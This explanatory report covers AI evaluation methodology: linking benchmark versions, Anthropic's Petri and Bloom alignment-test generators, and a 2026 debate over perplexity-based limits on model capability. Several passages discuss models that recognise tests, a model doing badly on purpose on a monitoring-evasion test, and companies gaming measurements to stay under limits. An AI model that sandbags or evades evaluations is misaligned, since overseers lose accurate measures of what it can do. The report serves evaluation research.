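Models I and J differ by 14 points on the new version but have the same score on the old one, so the old version can't show which is better. Their odds on the old version are infinite, and infinite odds can't be included in an average.

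The other three factors depend on one or two tasks. Model G failed only one old task, which gives it a factor of 107. If it had failed two, the factor would be 53, and if it had failed none, the factor would have no limit. If the task it failed was broken, G's true score was perfect and the factor of 107 is meaningless.

Dropping the perfect scores leaves out models that would have raised the linking factor, so the resulting estimate of about 80 is too low, even though it looks reasonable. This makes the converted threshold too high, and a dangerous model could score below it.

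Older models can't link the two versions either. Models A to E had useful scores on the old version, but they would probably score close to zero on a test this much harder, and at that level one lucky success changes the odds just as sharply. AISI's ranges have a similar gap between The Last Ones and Zero Energy. Two versions are best linked while some models score in the middle of the scale on both.

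### Putting many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, extends this kind of linking to many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how it uses item response theory, a method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In its usual form,

odds of success = e^(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. Each model needs to take only some of the tests, because the method connects tests through the models they have in common.

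That connection is weak when few models have taken the tests on both sides. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. According to *Epoch AI*, the public and internal data overlap so little that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's, although their charts use the same name for the index.

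### Shared code and government testers

A careful update takes a lot of work. In its revision, METR increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 and retested 14 models on the new suite. Retesting old models is better than linking because it avoids converting scores between suites.

METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI that many testers use. Shared software makes a protocol easier to repeat, since others can run the code that sets the prompts, tools and limits. But METR changed the tasks in the same update, so a shift in a model's horizon could come from either change. Running the old tasks on the new software would separate the two effects.

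Government bodies can maintain private tests that no company controls. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and several American models on the same 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with other agencies and universities. Having one tester use the same protocol for every model avoids the problem with Cybench, where each company ran the test its own way.

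### Letting models write the tests

Language models can now produce alignment tests faster than people can write them. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models, using 111 starting instructions.

Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures one behavior at a time. A user describes the behavior, and Bloom writes scenarios meant to bring it out, runs them on the model and scores how often and how strongly the behavior appears. It can write different scenarios every time, so a leaked scenario matters less. But the score then depends on the configuration and on the models that wrote and judged the scenarios, so a report has to name them all.

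Anthropic tested whether Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from models instructed to show one of 10 odd behaviors, and it could for nine of them. For the tenth, self-promotion, a manual review found that the ordinary model showed the behavior about as often as the instructed one. Anthropic also compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Given the sample size, the true correlation is probably between about 0.75 and 0.92.

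This is decent evidence that Bloom can measure behavior that a model displays openly. It is weaker evidence about hidden misbehavior, because the test models were following instructions and, unlike those in Sheshadri's audits, had not been trained to conceal anything.

Generated scenarios may also look like tests. Models are more likely to take a conversation for real use if Claude wrote it than if another model did, so switching the model that writes the scenarios could by itself change an alignment score. In 2026, Anthropic added a filter to Petri to catch unrealistic moves by the auditor. Such a filter removes only the clues it detects, and the model under test may notice others.

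### What upkeep costs

Outsiders can't repeat a private test. A partial remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The hash reveals no questions, and testers can use it later to show that the tasks haven't changed. A second tester still needs access to the tasks to judge whether the questions are any good.

Adding new tasks to an evaluation can make its trend harder to follow. METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. After METR revised its task suite, *METR Time Horizons* put current growth at about 10 times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Models may really be improving faster, but the new suite also has more than twice as many long tasks, which changes the estimates for the strongest models most. Keeping both versions public lets readers work out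 how much of the change comes from the suite.

Running models often costs less than designing the evaluation. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 per successful run, 11 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $4,700, while designing it took five months of work. Staff time is scarcer than money. METR says its limited capacity means it measures some models late and skips others.

A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen could itself help someone make one. A public hacking range is less worrying because its weaknesses are in a fake network, but attackers can still learn from it and its tasks can leak into training data. For both kinds of test, testers can reasonably publish the scoring rules, the number of tasks and the human results, and share the tasks only with other testers.

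### When a score becomes a rule

Developers already tie safety commitments to test scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned that such commitments depend on accurate evaluations and that capability evaluations were not on track to support them.

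In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a different sort of measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, consists of reducing it.

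Pachocki expects new transformative abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, along with more evaluation awareness and weaker alignment auditing. He suggested that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to monitor models reaches a set milestone. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, backed perplexity as a shared measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they didn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

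Perplexity avoids two of the problems that make benchmarks less informative over time. It has no hardest task for models to master, and it can be measured on text written after a model was trained, which can't have been in the training data. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete.

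Comparing companies is harder because log-perplexity depends on how each company's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities total 900 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, their log-perplexities are 0.90 and 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raises this problem for Anthropic, whose models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore appear closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone also used the same text.

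Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

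| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. A low log-perplexity shows that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high one doesn't show that it is weak, so perplexity is a poor way to rule out advanced capabilities.

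Kaplan's second objection is that a company could worsen its perplexity at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose a company trains its model to give one token in 100 a millionth of the probability it should. Log-perplexity rises by

0.01 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.14

which is about five times the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3. If the affected tokens were, say, one common word, later training could probably restore it, and the finished model would be almost as capable as before. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives.

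His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch's index to two things, the log-perplexity of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall:

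6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52

If companies had stopped improving perplexity, progress would have continued at about half its speed (95 percent interval: 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov warns that this estimate may not apply to the leading companies' closed models. It could also understate progress under a real limit, because companies would move money and staff from pretraining to methods the limit didn't cover.

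thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, is more favorable to the idea despite sharing some of these concerns, and suggests starting with the trend within each family of models, where differences in tokens and data matter less. On OpenAI's published curve, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, though almost three years separate them. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 is large.

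Kaplan would track three things besides perplexity: a capability score for the finished model, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of the danger but have weaknesses. The capability score depends on how well its tests are linked to one another. A company that wants to stay under a limit can put less effort into elicitation, which lowers the score without weakening the model. A model that recognizes a test of monitoring evasion might do badly on purpose.

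Companies have an incentive to make their models look better than they are on an ordinary benchmark, but worse when a limit applies. As a partial answer, Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the measurements. The auditors would need to choose the test text, the prompts and the number of attempts themselves, because a company could meet every reporting standard while choosing the settings that gave the lowest score.
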